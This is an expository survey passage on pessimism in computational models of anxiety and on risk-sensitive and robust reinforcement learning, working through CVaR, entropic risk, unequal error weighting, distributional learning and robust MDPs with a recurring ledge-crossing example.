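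The reason is easiest to see with a smaller balloon that always survives three pumps and bursts on the fourth. An agent with w = 1 pumps three times and cashes out. At w = 0.6, the agent expects a 40% chance that it will pump again after reaching three points and lose them. The third pump is then worth 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so the agent stops after two. At w = 0.2, the third pump is worth −1.4 and the second is worth 1 − 0.8 × 1.4 = −0.12, so the agent stops after one.

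Zorowitz and colleagues cite two studies in which more anxious people pumped the balloon less. But in *Neural processes in antecedent anxiety modulate risk-taking behavior*, making people anxious about money had no direct effect on the number of pumps, which averaged 9.2 in the anxious group and 9.5 in the control group. Brief worry in the laboratory may affect behavior differently from lasting anxiety. Even if anxious people do cash out early, this is weak evidence for this model in particular, because a person who dislikes risk or expects the balloon to burst sooner would do the same.

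The planning task has three successive choices, and the best route begins with a large loss, such as −70, and recovers it later. People tend to avoid that route, and some studies found that the tendency was stronger in people with more symptoms of anxiety or depression. Earlier researchers explained this as "aversive pruning", in which people stop thinking about a route once they see a large loss on it. In the simulation, the agent evaluates the whole route, but at w = 0.5 it avoids the loss because its value estimates allow for bad later choices that would fail to win the money back.

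Changing only what follows the loss could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose one route starts with a loss of 70 and leads to a choice between 140 and −20, while the other starts with a gain of 20 and leads to a choice between 20 and −20. An agent with w = 1 values the routes at 70 and 40, so it accepts the loss. At w = 0.5 they are worth −10 and 20, so the agent avoids it. If the 140 becomes 220, the first route is worth 30 even at w = 0.5, and the pessimistic agent switches to it, whereas someone who had stopped thinking at the loss would not notice the change.

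The last simulation concerns the free-choice premium, people's tendency to prefer an option that gives them a further choice, even if the choice brings no benefit. In the simulated task, a free option let the agent choose between two gambles and a fixed option assigned it one. Every gamble paid 1 or −1 with equal probability. Zorowitz and colleagues ran 1,000 agents at each of w = 1, 0.5 and 0, for 100 trials each, and measured their preference over the last 50. The optimistic agents preferred the free option, and pessimism weakened that preference.

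In the model, the premium comes from errors in the learned values. Suppose each gamble's estimated value is equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. The higher of two such estimates is 0.25 on average, and the lower is −0.25. A free choice is therefore worth 0.25 at w = 1, 0 at w = 0.5 and −0.25 at w = 0. If the model is right, anxious people will have a smaller premium than others, or will even prefer not to choose.

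Zorowitz and colleagues left this prediction for later experiments. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (2023) links the preference for choice to people's attitudes to risk and to how controllable their environment is. This is only indirectly relevant to the prediction, because people can dislike risk without doubting their own later choices. The study also mentions curiosity as a possible reason people seek choices, so a smaller premium in anxious people could have causes other than self-doubt.

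### Slow and fast predators

If anxiety distorts only beliefs about later choices, it should have no effect when there is no later choice. Zorowitz and colleagues found support for this in Fung, Qi and colleagues (2019), *Slow escape decisions are swayed by trait anxiety*. In that experiment, 28 participants lay in a brain scanner while a virtual predator approached along a runway. They earned 2 cents for every second they waited before fleeing. At a random distance the predator sped up, and anyone who hadn't already fled could no longer escape. Participants who were caught received a mild electric shock and lost the money from that trial.

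"Fast" predators tended to attack early and "slow" ones late, but they did not differ in how fast they moved. A questionnaire measured trait anxiety, a person's general tendency to be anxious.

People with higher anxiety scores fled earlier from slow predators, but anxiety had no detectable effect on when people fled from fast ones. Each extra point of anxiety increased the distance at which people fled by 0.57 units more for slow predators than for fast ones (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.67). On that estimate, a person who scored 10 points higher would flee when a slow predator was almost 6 units further away, on a runway of 90 units. The result also held when the analysis included trials in which the predator caught the participant.

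Zorowitz and colleagues describe fast predators as attacking immediately, which would leave no later choice to worry about. But the experiment's settings imply that fast predators approached for about 7 seconds on average before attacking, and slow ones for about 13. So people facing a fast predator also had to decide, moment by moment, whether to keep waiting. The model can therefore explain a smaller effect for fast predators more easily than it can explain no effect.

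Fung and colleagues instead proposed that anxiety affects brain circuits for deliberate decisions, which matter only when there is time to think. They also found that more anxious people escaped from slow predators more often but earned less money with all three types of predator, including an intermediate one. They accept that the study may have missed smaller effects of anxiety on the other escape decisions. The participants were not a clinical sample, and Daw was an author of both papers, so an independent group still needs to repeat the experiment, varying the number of later choices while keeping the time to think the same.

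Other results are mixed. In *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* (2023), people with more anxiety symptoms felt more anxious during the task but did not choose the safe option more often. The model predicts this if no choice in such a task affects later ones. Emory University's *Quantifying Multi-step Avoidance in Anxiety* should give a better test. The researchers plan to enrol 163 people from January 2027 and finish in June 2030. They will compare people with and without anxiety, and test whether changing how people avoid things in a laboratory task also changes what they avoid in everyday life.

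### Doubting oneself or doubting the world

An anxious person may trust her own choices but expect the world to respond badly to them. Zorowitz and colleagues point out that this belief would lower the same values and produce similar results in their simulations. They focused on people's own choices as a concrete example and did not claim these were the only possible source of pessimism. A person who is unsure what situation she is in could also show the same effect if she always assumes the more dangerous of the possibilities.

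Clinical theories differ on the same question. Self-efficacy theory emphasises people's doubts that they can cope, while theories of learned helplessness emphasise the belief that nobody could control the situation. In treatment, practice and praise might help someone who doubts her own skill, but would do little for someone who thinks that skill makes no difference.

An observer often can't tell from behaviour which of these beliefs a person holds. In the earlier ledge example, a 2% chance of stepping off and a 2% chance of wind give the same value, 3.53. If the railing stopped her from stepping off but did not protect her from the wind, her choice would show which belief she held, because only a person who doubts herself would give up 2 points to have it.

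Some of the evidence suggests that anxious people differ in their beliefs about the world. Zorowitz and colleagues also simulated a task in which people collect tokens near a sleeping predator, which wakes with a fixed probability and takes everything they have collected. In Bach (2015), *Anxiety-Like Behavioural Inhibition Is Normative under Environmental Threat-Reward Correlations*, trait anxiety changed how much people's hesitation depended on the level of threat and the size of the possible loss. Zorowitz and colleagues explain this as doubt about later choices, whereas Bach suggested that anxious people start with different expectations about how likely the threat is.

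A Princeton senior thesis, *Two Types of Pessimism in Anxiety* (2026), tries to measure the two beliefs separately. It replaces w with two parameters, one for pessimism about a person's own choices and one for pessimism about the environment's transition probabilities. People without a clinical diagnosis completed an online two-stage task designed to engage the parameters differently. They also filled in two questionnaires, one about how negatively they view problems and one about their sense of control over anxiety. The thesis reports preliminary evidence that the two kinds of pessimism are separable, with differences in the expected direction.

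That result depends on the model used to analyse the choices. A fuller model, which also estimated how quickly each person learned, did not reproduce the pattern. The thesis suggests that this is probably because different combinations of parameters explained the choices about equally well. For example, a slow learner may keep avoiding a safe option because their estimate of its value hasn't recovered from an early loss, and this can look like pessimism. For now, the thesis is better evidence that the distinction can be tested experimentally than that anxious people fall into two groups.

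### Worry as planning for the worst outcomes

Chris Gagne and Peter Dayan explain anxiety without assuming any false belief. In their account, a person may correctly predict her own choices and how the world will respond, but care mostly about the worst outcomes. They model this with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In their 2020 conference paper, *Avoidant behavior and pathological worry as optimal policies and optimal offline planning*, they argue that avoidance and worry can both be optimal for someone with an exaggerated aversion to risk.

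On this account, worry is a form of planning in which a person goes over possible disasters and looks for ways to prevent them. According to Mahajan and Seymour (2026), *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, Gagne and Dayan modelled this by combining CVaR with prioritised replay, in which an agent rehearses the experiences most useful for improving its plans. Zorowitz and colleagues had also suggested that worry might involve replaying too many bad sequences of events, but in their model those sequences contain mistakes the person wouldn't actually make.

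These accounts predict different choices in each version of the ledge. On the open ledge, a risk-averse person who cares only about the worst 5% of outcomes but trusts herself crosses, while a self-doubting person with κ = 0.05 takes the road. With the railing and a 1% chance that the crossing fails, the worst 5% of outcomes average −12, so the risk-averse person refuses to cross and the self-doubting person crosses. Proof of her own competence should reassure the self-doubting person but not the risk-averse one, who already trusts herself.

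Some human evidence also supports this account. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), Gagne and Dayan fitted a CVaR model to people's choices in a two-step decision task and found that a large minority of healthy volunteers were strongly risk-averse. *Decision-Making, Pro-variance Biases and Mood-Related Traits* (2024) used a task based on playing cards and found, in both its original sample and its replication, that the fitted CVaR parameter was correlated with scores for rumination, the habit of repeatedly going over negative thoughts. This correlation is more direct evidence of a link with a mood-related trait than the simulations provide, but it can't show whether risk aversion leads people to ruminate.

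Exaggerated risk aversion is difficult to tell from pessimistic beliefs in practice. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, warn that existing tasks are poor at distinguishing even the different ways of applying CVaR to a series of decisions. In a 2025 study of mice exploring an unfamiliar object, *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, the data could not show whether the timid mice expected more danger or gave bad outcomes more weight.

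Worry may also reflect trouble disengaging from threats, rather than a mistaken prediction or a sensible response to a strong dislike of risk. *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* (2022) reports preliminary signs, from an exploratory analysis, that people who worry a lot keep pursuing the goal of avoiding punishment after they should have dropped it. The Sharp Lab's *worry as planning* project describes worriers as planning against threats when planning only harms them, perhaps because they have poor control over when to plan. Such a person could value every action correctly and still be unable to stop thinking about the dangerous ones.

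## Risk measures applied to the return

A person who trusts her own later choices can still fear bad luck, and a designer can build the same attitude into an agent. An action value of this kind keeps Q-learning's maximum over later actions and changes only the average over what the environment may do. A risk measure, written ρ, takes the place of that average:

Q(s,a) = ρ[ R(s,a) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) ]

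The quantity in brackets is random because the next state s′ is random, and ρ turns the quantity's distribution into one number. The equation gives the ordinary optimal value if ρ is the mean and Heger's Q̂ if ρ is the minimum. Most risk-sensitive methods use something in between.

The ledge with the railing is a convenient test. As before, the crossing gives a return of 10 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01, for an average of 8.9, and the road always gives 5.

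### Giving bad surprises more weight

Q-learning moves a table entry by a fixed fraction of the prediction error, which is the bootstrap target minus the old value. In 2002, Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed a larger fraction for bad surprises than for good ones. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, state the rule in a general form. For action values it reads as follows, with δ for the prediction error and c for the learning rate (α will stand for something else below):

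Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + c(1 − η)δ if δ is zero or positive
Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + c(1 + η)δ if δ is negative

The parameter η lies between −1 and 1. At zero the rule is Q-learning, and positive values make the agent cautious.

The entry settles where the upward and downward moves balance. For the crossing with η = 0.5, that means 0.99 × 0.5 × (10 − v) = 0.01 × 1.5 × (v + 100), which gives v = 6.76. This equals the ordinary average with the odds of failure tripled from 1:99 to 3:99. Because the rule multiplies the odds, the probability of failure still affects the value, unlike under Heger's minimum. The agent crosses at any η below 0.65. As η approaches 1, the upward moves shrink to zero and the value approaches −100.

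The rule needs no more memory or data than Q-learning, and the effect of a false report of a fall fades as safe crossings accumulate. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) generalises the rule by passing the prediction error through a utility function, a curve that sets how much each error counts, and proves that a Q-learning version converges. Unequal weighting is the case where the curve is two straight lines. The paper also found that a risk-sensitive model fitted people's choices significantly better, and that the model's values correlated with activity in several brain areas where ordinary Q-values did not.

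### The entropic measure

An older approach, which Delétang and colleagues trace to Howard and Matheson in 1972, converts outcomes with an exponential before averaging them and then converts the average back:

ρ(X) = −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λX)]

This is the entropic risk measure. The coefficient λ is positive for a cautious agent; as it goes to zero the measure becomes the mean, and as it grows without limit the measure becomes the minimum. The Bellman equation is

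Q(s,a) = −(1/λ) log Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) exp(−λ[R(s,a) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)])

The crossing is worth 8.02 at λ = 0.01 and −14.7 at λ = 0.05. The fall has a 1% probability in both cases, but its contribution to the average of the exponentials rises from about 3% at the lower λ to 71% at the higher one. The agent stops crossing when λ exceeds about 0.024.

For small λ, the entropic measure is close to the mean minus λ/2 times the variance, an expansion that *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets out. The approximation is convenient because means and variances are easy to estimate. For the crossing, whose variance is about 120, it gives 8.30 at λ = 0.01, which is close enough. At λ = 0.05 it gives 5.91, so a designer who relied on it would send the agent across, even though the road is better under the exact measure.

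The coefficient λ also depends on the units of reward. With λ = 0.005, the crossing is worth 8.54 and the agent takes it. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the crossing is worth −147 and the road is worth 50, so the agent no longer crosses. To keep the agent's behaviour the same, the designer also has to divide λ by ten. Unequal weighting doesn't need this adjustment, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every value by ten.

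Learning an entropic value from experience is harder than learning a mean. The entropic value of a single outcome is the outcome itself, so an agent that averages these values gets the mean, which is 8.9 in the crossing example, whatever λ is. Delétang and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the weight on each error varies smoothly with its size, between 0 and 2. They proved that this rule converges to the exact entropic value if the targets are normally distributed, but in a test with uniformly distributed data it converged to the wrong value. The rule does much worse in the crossing example, where it converges to about 7.7 at λ = 0.05, because a weight of at most 2 cannot give a one-in-a-hundred catastrophe as much influence as the exponential does.

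Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found a rule that does work for any distribution with bounded errors. For problems without discounting, it is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + c(1 − exp(−λδ))

The entry stops moving on average when the mean of exp(−λδ) is 1, and rearranging that condition gives the entropic measure. But the steps are uneven. At λ = 0.05, a fall from a value of 10 lowers the entry by 244c, while even the largest good surprise raises it by at most c. The learning rate therefore has to be small, and the agent needs many crossings to recover from each fall.

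### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which Gagne and Dayan used in their account of worry, averages the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the crossing with α = 0.05, the worst 5% of outcomes are the 1% that fall and another 4% that get across, so the value is (0.01 × −100 + 0.04 × 10)/0.05 = −12. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, and at any α up to 0.01 it is −100. The agent takes the road if α is below 0.22. Unlike λ, α has a plain meaning that doesn't depend on the units of reward.

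An equivalent formula makes CVaR easier to optimise:

CVaR(X) = max over z of { z − (1/α) E[max(z − X, 0)] }

The number z is a target, and the formula subtracts 1/α from it for every point by which the outcome falls short. For the crossing, the best target is 10. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2026) describes how an agent can learn CVaR from single transitions by choosing z along with its action. A safe crossing then counts as 10 and a fall as 10 − 20 × 110 = −2,190, and the long-run average is −12. These sampled values are very noisy, and they become noisier as α shrinks.

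| Measure | Value of the crossing | Choice, with the road worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.9 | Cross |
| Entropic, λ = 0.01 | 8.02 | Cross |
| Unequal weighting, η = 0.5 | 6.76 | Cross |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −12 | Road |
| Entropic, λ = 0.05 | −14.7 | Road |
| Minimum | −100 | Road |

On the original ledge, nothing happens by chance, so every one of these measures gives the certain return of 10, as Heger's Q̂ did. An agent that picks 5% of its actions at random will still fall on 7.3% of its crossings. Risk measures therefore don't replace pessimism about the agent's own actions. A designer who wants one method to cover both chance in the environment and the agent's random actions can include those actions in the environment's transition probabilities. The worst 5% of crossings then all end in a fall, and CVaR at that level is −100.

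### The whole return or every step

In a problem with several steps, the designer can apply the risk measure once, to the distribution of the whole return, or at every step, to the value of the next state, as in the Bellman equations above. The two choices can give very different results for CVaR, but they give the same result for the mean, because an average of averages is the overall average.

Suppose an agent makes ten moves, each with a 5% chance of losing 1 point. The worst 5% of complete runs lose 2.25 points on average. If the agent instead applies CVaR at each step, it treats the loss on every move as certain and expects to lose all 10 points, though the real chance of that is about one in ten trillion. It would therefore give up 5 points to avoid the moves, which it would not do if it applied CVaR to the total return. *RASR* (2022) describes the step-by-step form as typically overly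 conservative.

The step-by-step measure isn't always the more cautious of the two. On the ledge with wind, where each of the three forward moves has a 1% chance of a fall, the step-by-step value is −43.7, while the worst 5% of complete crossings average −55.3. The step-by-step calculation raises the chance of a fall on each move from 1% to 20%, so over three moves falls get 49% of the weight. Falls happen in 2.97% of complete crossings, so they make up 59% of the worst 5%. If the alternative were a sure loss of 50, the agent would cross under the step-by-step measure but not under the other.

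| Problem | CVaR of the whole return, worst 5% | CVaR at every step, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten moves, each with a 5% chance of losing 1 | −2.25 | −10 |
| Three squares, each with a 1% chance of a fall | −55.3 | −43.7 |

CVaR of the whole return seems to better describe what most people would want, but the best action can then depend on rewards the agent has already received. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of losing 200 points before it reaches the fork, where it chooses between the railed ledge and the road. If it has lost the points, every outcome still possible is among the worst 5%. Only the average matters there, so it should cross the ledge, which yields 8.9 on average. If it hasn't lost the points, a fall would be among the worst 5% of outcomes, while the ordinary gain of 10 would add little to the CVaR, so it should take the road. This plan has a CVaR of −73.4, compared with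 −75 for always taking the road and −92 for always crossing.

The agent faces the same fork with the same options in both cases, but it takes more risk after bad luck, which a designer may not want. The plan is also unstable, because an agent that recalculated CVaR after the loss, counting only future rewards, would find −12 for the crossing and 5 for the road, and would switch to the road. Ruszczyński and Zhang call measures that rule this out "time consistent". Under a time-consistent measure, if two plans give the same reward now and one is at least as good from the next step onwards, that plan is also at least as good today. Under mild conditions, only measures built up step by step have this property.

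For the same reason, a value table over ordinary states isn't enough to find the best policy. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the principle behind the usual Bellman optimality equations fails for CVaR.

### Bad luck on a budget

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that CVaR of the whole return at level α equals the lowest average return an adversary can cause by changing the transition probabilities. The adversary can multiply the probability of any transition by some factor, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1 and the product of the factors along any path is at most 1/α. With α = 0.05, this limit is 20. On the railed ledge, the adversary raises the chance of failure from 1% to 20%, which makes the average return 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12.

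The limit applies to the whole path. In the problem with ten moves, an adversary who makes the first loss certain has multiplied its probability by 20 and can't make any later loss more likely. Under the step-by-step measure, the limit of 20 applies to each move separately, so the adversary makes all ten losses certain. An agent that maximises CVaR is therefore also protected against errors in the model's probabilities, provided that they stay within the limit for the whole path. Robust Markov decision processes assume such errors from the start.

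Chow and colleagues used this result to plan. They added the current risk level y to the state and wrote, in terms of rewards,

V(s,y) = maxₐ { R(s,a) + γ min over ξ of Σₛ′ ξ(s′) P(s′|s,a) V(s′, yξ(s′)) }

where ξ(s′) is the adversary's factor for next state s′ and can be at most 1/y. The risk level changes as the agent goes along. On the windy ledge it starts at 5%, and after a safe first square it tightens to about 4%. This tightening makes the whole-return value lower there than the step-by-step one, which goes back to 5% at each square.

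They tested the method on a 64 × 53 grid with 80 obstacles. Each move cost 1, hitting an obstacle cost 40 and ended the run, and 5% of moves went in a random direction. They planned on an accurate map, then shifted each obstacle by one square with probability 0.5 and ran each policy 400 times. The policy that minimised average cost failed more than 120 times. The policy for α = 0.11 failed only 5 times, even though neither policy was planned to allow for errors in the map. Its successful runs cost 18.9 on average, about 4% more than the 18.1 for the other policy.

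### Where the decomposition fails

Chow and colleagues also claimed that their equation finds the best policy, and other researchers built on it, including for planning the motion of automated vehicles. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed with a very small example that the claim is false, no matter how finely the planner divides the risk levels.

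The agent starts in one of two states, each with probability one half, and α is 0.5. In the second state it receives 10 and has no choice. In the first, it can take 0 for certain or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. If it plans to take the 0, the worst half of outcomes are all 0, so CVaR is 0. If it plans to gamble, the worst half consists of the −50s, which have probability 0.2 overall, and some of the 10s, so CVaR is −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

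The error arises because the decomposed equation lets the agent choose its action after seeing the adversary's weights. In reality, the agent commits to a plan first, and the adversary then shifts probability to wherever that plan does worst. Against the safe plan, the adversary would put all the weight on the first state. In the decomposed equation, doing so would make the agent switch to the gamble, which has a mean of 40, so the adversary stops at a weight of 0.6 and the calculated value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. At that weight, the gamble and the sure 0 look equally good in the first state. A planner that breaks the tie in favour of the gamble gets a policy worth −14 but calculates its value as 4.

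Hau and colleagues found a worse failure in a published decomposition of entropic value at risk, a measure related to CVaR. That decomposition can give too high a value even for a fixed policy. The CVaR mistake is also serious because it makes a plan look safer than it is, but it affects only the search for the best policy, so the designer loses the guarantee that no better policy exists. Chow and colleagues' equation still gives the right CVaR for a fixed policy, and the equivalence between CVaR and a budgeted adversary still holds. The collision counts from the grid also remain valid because they came from running the policies.

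Methods that add the total reward so far to the state, instead of the risk level, remain correct. For a given target z, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall, which is an ordinary expected value, and the planner repeats this for different targets. But the running total can take very many values. Researchers had turned to risk levels partly to avoid this problem, since a risk level always lies between 0 and 1.

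### Learning the distribution of returns

A table of mean values doesn't contain the information that CVaR needs. The railed crossing and a sure 8.9 have the same mean but very different tails. Distributional reinforcement learning keeps an estimate of the whole distribution for each action. If Z(s,a) stands for the random return, it satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

Z(s,a) has the same distribution as R(s,a) + γZ(s′,a′)

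The learner can store the distribution as a list of quantiles. The quantile at level τ is the return that a fraction τ of outcomes fall below. After each step, the learner takes a value from the next state's list, adds the reward just received, and compares this target with each quantile for the current action. It raises the quantile by cτ if the target is higher and reduces it by c(1 − τ) if the target is lower. For τ = 0.05, the increases and decreases balance when 5% of targets are below the quantile. These steps have a fixed size, whereas under Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule they grow with the error.

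With 100 equally spaced quantiles per action, the agent estimates CVaR at 5% by averaging the lowest five. For the crossing, one of these is −100 and four are 10, which gives the correct −12. With only 20 quantiles, the lowest one represents the worst 5% by its midpoint, at 2.5%. Only 1% of crossings end in a fall, so this quantile is 10 and so is the estimated CVaR. The estimate doesn't reflect the falls, even if the agent has seen many of them. The agent therefore needs more quantiles when the failures that the designer cares about are rarer.

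The distribution also depends on how the agent will choose its next action a′. If the learner picks a′ by its mean return, as in Q-learning, the stored distributions describe a risk-neutral agent. If it picks a′ by the CVaR of the return still to come, it ignores rewards already received. At the fork after the loss of 200 points, such an agent takes the road and gets a CVaR of −75 instead of the best possible −73.4. The difference is small here, but it shows that the state still needs to include the running total of rewards, even with a better estimate of the distribution.

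### Total reward without discounting

Without discounting, applying the entropic measure at each step gives the same value as applying it once to the whole return, so the two approaches do not conflict. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so past rewards multiply the expected exponential of every option by the same factor and do not affect the comparison.

With discounting, the best policy under the entropic risk measure depends on the time as well as the state. If a return is multiplied by 0.95, its entropic value is 0.95 times the original return's value at a coefficient of 0.95λ, so the agent becomes less cautious about later events. With λ = 0.05, the best plan is not to cross the railed ledge if the agent reaches it at once, but to cross if it arrives fifteen steps later, when the effective coefficient has dropped to 0.023. In *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with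 ERM and EVaR*, Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) showed that without discounting, a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal if every policy eventually ends the episode. They suggest that total reward may be the better criterion for many risk-averse problems.

That condition keeps the mean finite but not necessarily the entropic value. Suppose an agent retries a task until it succeeds, failing each attempt with probability one half and losing 1 point per failure. The average loss is 1 point. With each extra failure, the probability halves while the exponential of the total loss grows by a factor of exp(λ), so the sum of their products is infinite once λ reaches about 0.69. Su and colleagues handle this by setting limits on the prediction error in their Q-learning rule, and the algorithm returns minus infinity if an error exceeds them. If the limits are too narrow, the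 algorithm can miss a good solution, while limits that are too wide delay detection of a diverging value.

They also extended the method to entropic value at risk, or EVaR, which replaces λ with a level α between 0 and 1. The algorithm learns values for many coefficients λ at once, adds log(α)/λ to each result, and keeps the highest. They prefer EVaR because it is coherent and closely approximates CVaR. Among other standard conditions, coherence requires that multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the value by ten, which is not true of the entropic measure. The approximation to CVaR can be loose for rare catastrophes. For the railed crossing at α = 0.05, EVaR is about −74, while CVaR is −12.

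The main test was a version of cliff walking in which 9% of moves go in a wrong direction. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 2, and each fall carries a penalty of 0.5 to 0.9 and sends the agent back. At α = 0.2, the learned values matched those from an exact calculation after about 20,000 samples, and the standard deviation across six random seeds was 0.015. This is good evidence that the rule converges when the table is small.

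The comparison between risk levels is less convincing. Over 48,000 simulated episodes, the policy for α = 0.2 had an average return of 1.92, and every return was above 0. The policy for α = 0.6, which should have been less cautious, averaged −0.074. Since EVaR cannot exceed the mean, the second policy has a negative EVaR at every level, while the first policy's returns imply a positive one. On these figures, the policy for α = 0.2 is better even at level 0.6. A higher tolerance for risk can't explain the low average, because it should have raised the mean or left it unchanged.

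### Step-by-step risk from small samples

Ruszczyński and Zhang accept the step-by-step form because it is time-consistent, and look for a measure that is easy to learn. Their "mini-batch" measure draws a batch of N possible next states, takes the worst value among them, and averages these worst values over many batches. With N = 2, a batch for the crossing is worth 10 unless at least one draw is a fall, which happens 1.99% of the time, so the crossing's value is 7.81. Each pair of draws gives an unbiased estimate of this value, and N can stay small. The designer can also make the measure milder by mixing it with the ordinary mean.

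The agent must be able to draw several next states from the same state, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible on real equipment. It is also easy when training a language model, because the model can answer the same prompt many times. Suppose 1% of a model's answers score −100 for being harmful and the rest score 10, while a blander style always scores 5. If training uses the worst of two answers, the first style's expected score is 7.81, which is better than the blander style's 5. If it uses the worst of five, the first style's expected score falls to 4.61, which is worse. The randomness here comes from the model's own sampling, so the measure counts the agent's mistakes, unlike the values for the ledge, which assumed perfect later choices.

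For large problems, Ruszczyński and Zhang replace the table with a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe each state and action. They prove an upper limit on the regret, the total amount by which the learner falls short of the best policy over all episodes. The limit grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero. But the limit also includes the factor N to the power H − 1, where H is the number of steps in an episode. With N = 2, that factor is 128 for 8 steps and more than 500,000 for 20, so the guarantee is of practical use only for short tasks. They cite a proof that, for the entropic measure, exponential growth of this kind can't be avoided in general.

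Ruszczyński and Zhang tested their agents on two short tasks. In the assignment task, eight jobs of random value arrive one at a time, and the agent gives each to one of its remaining workers, whose skill multiplies the job's value. In one version, the payment is also random. In the betting task, the agent spreads 3 units of capital over five options with unknown payoffs, eight times in a row. They trained the agents with N = 2 and evaluated the assignment policies over 10,000 new episodes.

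| Task | Risk-neutral: mean | Risk-neutral: standard deviation | Risk-averse: mean | Risk-averse: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment, fixed payments | 2.449 | 0.608 | 2.432 | 0.585 |
| Assignment, random payments | 2.452 | 0.882 | 2.427 | 0.871 |
| Betting, eight stages | 13.010 | 2.411 | 12.960 | 2.344 |

In each case the risk-averse policy gives up at most 1% of the mean and reduces the standard deviation by 1% to 4%. Ruszczyński and Zhang attribute the small differences in the assignment task to how little control the agent has over its risk. The standard deviation is also an indirect test because it treats unusually good results as risk. The measure that the agent optimised counts those results in a policy's favour and gives extra weight only to worse ones.

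In a four-stage version of the betting task, the risk-averse policy sometimes also had the higher mean. This could not happen if the policies were computed exactly, because the risk-neutral policy would then have the highest possible mean. Ruszczyński and Zhang think the features describe the problem crudely and that risk aversion makes the learned policy less sensitive to the resulting errors. The advantage was larger when the agent had poor prior information about the payoffs, which fits that explanation. It disappeared in the eight-stage version.

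## Worst cases over models of the environment

Risk measures such as CVaR take the environment's probabilities as given. The railed ledge has a CVaR of −12 at the 5% level because its chance of failure is 1%. If the chance were 3%, the CVaR would be −56. A designer who estimated the chance of failure from a simulator or a few dozen crossings may not know which is right.

### A separate worst case for each action

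A robust Markov decision process allows for this doubt by replacing the single transition function with a set. For each state and action, the uncertainty set U(s,a) contains every distribution over next states that the designer considers possible. The action value assumes the worst of these distributions and the agent's own best later actions:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ min over p in U(s,a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

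The minimum picks a distribution, and the agent still averages over the outcomes under that distribution. If the set has only one member, the equation gives the ordinary optimal value. If the set contains every distribution over the states that can follow, the minimum puts all the probability on the worst of them, and the result is Heger's Q̂. Step-by-step CVaR lies between these two cases. Its set contains every distribution that can be made by multiplying the true probabilities by factors of up to 1/α.

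The standard references are Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), whose main results Wang and Zou (2021) summarise in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*. With discounting, the robust Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and dynamic programming finds it if the designer knows the set of possible models. The problem is also a game against nature, which picks the transition probabilities, and the value is the same whichever player commits to a plan first. According to *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Iyengar found that solving a robust problem takes only modestly more computation than solving an ordinary one.

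These results need the set to be "rectangular", which means that the choice of transition probabilities for one state and action doesn't restrict the choice for any other. Suppose the wind on the ledge blows from the east or the west all day. An east wind blows the agent off the first square on 3% of moves and leaves the third square sheltered, while a west wind does the reverse. In either wind the ledge is worth −100 + 110 × 0.97 = 6.7, so the agent should cross. But the robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum at each square, as if the wind could change direction halfway. This gives the ledge a value of −100 + 110 × 0.97² = 3.50, so the agent takes the road.

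Requiring a single wind direction would remove this excess caution, but the Bellman equation would no longer work. The third square is worth 10 in an east wind and 6.7 in a west wind, and a value table stores only one number per square. The worst case for the route also can't be found by combining the worst cases for its squares. If the agent can't observe the wind, its best action may depend on everything that has happened so far, because earlier gusts are evidence of the direction. Designers usually accept the rectangular set and its extra caution.

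### The contamination model

Wang and Zou wanted an agent to learn robust values from a single stream of experience, without knowing any of the probabilities in advance. They used the contamination model, which assumes that the environment follows the training distribution p most of the time and can do anything at all with a small probability R:

U(s,a) = { (1 − R)p + Rq, where q is any distribution over states }

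This R is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses, and it has nothing to do with the reward function R(s,a). The worst q puts all its probability on the state with the lowest value. The bootstrap target is therefore

r + γ [ (1 − R) maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) + R minₓ maxₐ′ Q(x,a′) ]

where x runs over all the states in the problem. (Wang and Zou work with costs, so their maxima and minima are the other way round.) With a reward of −1, a next state worth 8, a lowest state value of −100, R = 0.02 and no discounting, the target is −1 + 0.98 × 8 − 0.02 × 100 = 4.84.

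Each update needs only one observed transition because the formula is linear in p, which makes the average of many sampled targets the correct robust target. The agent needs no more memory than in Q-learning. Wang and Zou proved that the values converge with probability 1 under the usual conditions on learning rates. They also showed that robust Q-learning needs at most a constant factor more samples than ordinary Q-learning. In their experiments, robust Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning when the training environment differed from the real one.

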